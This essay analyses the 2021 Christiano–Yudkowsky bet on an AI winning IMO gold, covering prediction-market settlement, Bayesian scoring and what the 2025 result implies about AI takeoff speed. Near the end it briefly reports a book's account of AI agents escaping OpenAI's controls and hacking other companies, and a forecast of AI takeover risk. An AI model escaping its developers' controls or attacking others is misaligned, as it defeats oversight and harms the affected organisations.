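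No developer seems to have announced an AI result near this level for 2022 or 2023. The claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem therefore appears to have failed in all four years, as Christiano had expected. This did not count against Yudkowsky, because he had not taken up Christiano's offer of extra credit for also betting on the hardest problem.

### How the market settled

Traders on Manifold revised their estimates several times before the contest. Soon after the market opened in 2022, one of them bet the price down from 58% to 40% and called it a steal. In July 2024 the price rose by about 20 points when an online article, later withdrawn, reported DeepMind's silver-level result too early, and by roughly 30 more after the official announcement. By early 2025 the market had reached 85%, which one trader called "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

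It then fell to about 45% on 12 July 2025. Some traders had pointed out in the spring that leading language models scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the contest that helps select the American team, and that AlphaProof had needed days. Few seem to have expected a language model to win gold by writing proofs in ordinary prose.

OpenAI's announcement sent the price to 93%, but a reader who posted the news under Christiano's original post doubted that it met the bet's standards yet, though it looked "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. Another reader thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability by the end of 2025.

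The same results could fall short under different terms. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money market with about $1 million in trades, relied on either the IMO Grand Challenge or a separate competition, the AIMO Prize, to declare a winner. Its "Yes" shares sold for as little as a tenth of a cent.

The Manifold market resolved YES after Christiano, who lost the bet, confirmed the result, according to a later comment under his post. The exact day is uncertain. Some copies of the market page say "resolved Dec 9" with the outcome "N/A", but they also show traders arguing about a 2025 contest that had not yet taken place, so December 9 cannot be the date of the YES resolution.

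## Working out what the result says about takeoff

### The one bit of credit

Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%. Gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so he scored one bit better than Christiano when it happened. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have scored about an eighth of a bit better, because his 92% was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

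An observer who trusted the two men equally before the result would have averaged their forecasts and put the chance of gold at 12%. After the 2025 result, this observer should give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. Had every AI failed, the weights would have been about 52% for Christiano and 48% for Yudkowsky. Both men thought failure was much more likely, so they had picked a test that would probably provide very little evidence. By his own probabilities, each could expect at most a twentieth of a bit of evidence favoring his forecast over the other's.

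The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so Yudkowsky would have earned the same single bit if he had said 67% and Christiano 33%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit than that for predicting an unlikely event, and so had encouraged him to state a higher probability in advance.

A commenter on the 2022 post thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was "far too strong" because neither man had spent much effort on the question. The commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5% after a gold, and Christiano's by 0.5% without one. A gold in 2022 would also have counted for more than one in 2025, the last year the bet allowed.

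Christiano replied that the doubling follows if the two forecasters are parts of one combined forecast, but he agreed that readers might update less. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while readers want to know whose general picture of AI is right, and they already know some of what the bet would tell them about the two. He moved the doubling to a footnote and accepted that it was unreasonable advice. One bit is therefore a fair score for these two numbers, but it doesn't justify doubling one's trust in everything Yudkowsky says about AI.

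### The updates Christiano promised

Christiano had also written that he would take a gold as evidence that powerful AI was closer, and that engineering effort and social facts would limit takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling would. He gave rough figures for two beliefs, and the rest of this table follows from them by Bayes' rule.

| Belief | Before | After a gold | After no gold (implied) | How many times likelier gold is if the belief is true (implied) |
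|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% | 2.3 |

A gold would have raised Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That moves the odds from 3:7 to even, multiplying them by seven-thirds, or about 2.3. Since he put gold at 8% overall, he must have thought it about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% likely otherwise. Four years without a gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff by two percentage points, to 28%, because his expected probability after the contest has to equal his probability before it (8% of 50 plus 92% of 28 is about 30).

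Much of the update should have happened before the companies announced their results. At one point before then, traders on Manifold put the chance of gold at about 45%. If progress in mathematics bears on takeoff only through the chance of gold, somebody who accepted that estimate and Christiano's figures should already have put the chance of hard takeoff at about 38%. The announcements should then have added the remaining 12 points, bringing it to about 50%.

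Christiano also called the bet mostly a brute test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky favoured similar methods for theorem proving. It also didn't test extrapolation, in his view, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so he argued that a jump there would not count against steady progress in crowded fields. The field also mattered little to the economy, so a gold could not show whether investors pour money into important technologies before takeoff.

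These exclusions cover most of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff, which makes a rise from 30% to 50% seem too large. The remaining reason for the rise is his admission that a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and that his own error bars were too narrow. A forecaster who learns that should also widen the range for takeoff, but 20 points is a large update from one surprise in a neglected field.

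### Reasons to update less

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. Christiano's post had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". Both conditions held, but he never said how much smaller the update would be. His forecasts of 8% for gold and 4% for the hardest problem give a hint. Assuming that an AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold, about half of his probability of gold was for the less impressive outcome that occurred, gold without the hardest problem.

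The 2025 exam also happened to be a poor test. Epoch AI compared its problems with those of earlier years using ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rates "brutal" problems at 50. Five of the six problems in 2025 were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was one of three rated 50 in that period.

| Problem | Rating | Subject | What it asks of a person | How the two models did |
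|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | A single insight | Replaced the insight with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Trying the obvious steps | Took the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Working through many cases | Took the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Trying the obvious steps | Took the usual human route |
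| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Creativity and abstraction, in a long solution | Did not find the right answer |

Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that, in the larger cases, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and repeating this leads to a case that is easy to check. The models proved the same step in paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they could not picture it.

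Epoch AI argues that AI could already do work of this standard. In May 2025 Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The public Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 of the 2025 IMO and earned substantial part marks on both problems rated 15, when it had four tries and could pick the best of 32 drafts. The gold added evidence of reliability, because each model submitted one proof per problem and got all five right, in writing that no computer can check automatically.

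This is a good argument that well-informed observers learned little in July 2025 that they had not already learned by May. It is a much weaker argument for a small update since the bet, because Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, when AI could do none of this. Christiano had also allowed for an easy paper as one way AI could win gold, so Yudkowsky was lucky, but both forecasts should already have accounted for that kind of luck.

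Christiano's account of his error, which he posted on Manifold before the contest, also partly supports a smaller update. If Yudkowsky picked the one forecast he most disagreed with out of dozens, its failure is weaker evidence about the others. But Christiano did not think the main explanation was this selection or his overrating of problems in his own field. Public AI progress in mathematics over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress that fast about one time in ten, which is close to the 8% he gave, so the result is a surprise but a poor reason to think his method was broken.

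### Language models instead of theorem provers

Christiano wrote in the same comment that he had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem prover like GPT-f winning gold, probably in a year when 28 points were enough. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, improvised combinatorics, and problem 6 gave him no reason to change his mind. But the models that won gold were general-purpose reasoning models, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), and they needed 35 points.

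That makes the result more important than the one he had allowed for. A program that won by grinding through algebra would have been useless for almost anything else. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited the company's gold to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and to letting the model think for longer. If that is right, the same methods should help with other work that experts can judge but computers cannot easily check, including some AI research.

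But both companies had trained their models on selected mathematics, so outsiders could not tell how far the skill would carry over. Harmonic's specialised formal system also reached the same score, so the bet would have come out the same way that summer with the older approach alone. The generality of the winning models is good evidence that transformative AI was closer than Christiano had thought, but it is less clear what it implies about the shape of takeoff.

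One can read the result as a jump. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that theorem proving seemed to be missing one trick, and training models to reason at length could well be that trick. In the spring of 2025, leading public models scored below 5% on the American olympiad, and by July two companies' models had reached gold at the IMO. Nobody extending the public trend from March would have expected this, and it surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers.

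Wei's announcement also supports the opposite reading. He listed four mathematics tests by how long the best humans need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for the first that models mastered, then 1, then 10, and about 100 for the IMO. That looks like steady progress. Epoch AI had judged in March that the models then available had much of what they needed for the American problems and that small improvements would be enough, so the score of 5% made the later rise look steeper than it was. Several companies also reached the same score within days. By 2025 mathematics was no longer neglected, as it had been in Christiano's list, and he expects a field to have no clear leader once many rivals enter it.

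Broader measures show that AI progress sped up, but without a sudden jump. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The trend broke upwards, as Yudkowsky had said some would. But a near-doubling of pace over a couple of years, shared among competing firms, is much closer to Christiano's picture of takeoff than to a sudden jump to overwhelming power.

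### What has happened since July 2025

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at that year's IMO, which only seven of 666 human contestants matched. An American investor then reported full marks for four more models, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Christiano had given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by his deadline. A perfect score includes that problem, however one defines "hardest", so AI solved it one year after the deadline. AI had gone from a silver-medal score to a perfect one in two years. This fits both views, because Yudkowsky had predicted that such intervals would shrink and Christiano would probably have extended the same trend.

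AI soon produced results in research mathematics too. In July 2025, Reuters' *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reported one expert's view that AI was less than a year from solving open problems. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Another OpenAI model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and continued since, relays the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account of how he learned of that proof. These results strengthen the case for early transformative AI. They also fit Yudkowsky's claim that AI can become astonishingly good at something before it has much visible effect on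 the economy, though Christiano never expected theorem proving to have a large economic effect.

The most dramatic chart shows pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. OpenAI published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

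Taken alone, that is the kind of break Yudkowsky expected. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same data more modestly, as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the backlog at once, with plenty of spare computing power. That would make the break a one-off, but it would still fit poorly with Christiano's argument, which assumes that competing firms do not leave easy improvements unused for long. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices show no matching break, which fits Christiano's view better.

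The evidence closest to the original dispute concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist instead suggested that OpenAI doubled its pace once in 2024, when it adopted reasoning training, and that Anthropic did the same a year or so later. On either account, the speed-up so far is about twofold, the kind of partial, measurable acceleration that Christiano expected to come before anything overwhelming. Yudkowsky's argument about the atomic pile also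 allows for it, because the pile was nearly critical for a while before it became critical.

Christiano defines slow takeoff in terms of world output, which has not begun anything like a four-year doubling. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, also argues for judging takeoff by its effects on the outside world. One such measure is how many years' worth of ordinary progress in batteries, materials or robotics happens in each calendar year once AI can do the scientists' thinking. The main test by these measures is still to come, and olympiad scores are a weak guide to its outcome.

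*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes a year in which AI's effects became very visible, as coding agents automated hours of programming work and agents escaped OpenAI's controls and hacked other companies. Warning signs on that scale fit Christiano's expectation of upheaval before the end better than they fit a world that looks normal until its last seconds, but they have lasted months, and Christiano had expected years.

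Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2022. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. In 2022 he had promised to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only to 40% if AI won gold, so most of this shift must come from other evidence. The shift also brings him closer to Yudkowsky on takeoff. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027, world output could complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling only if superintelligence took years to transform the economy.
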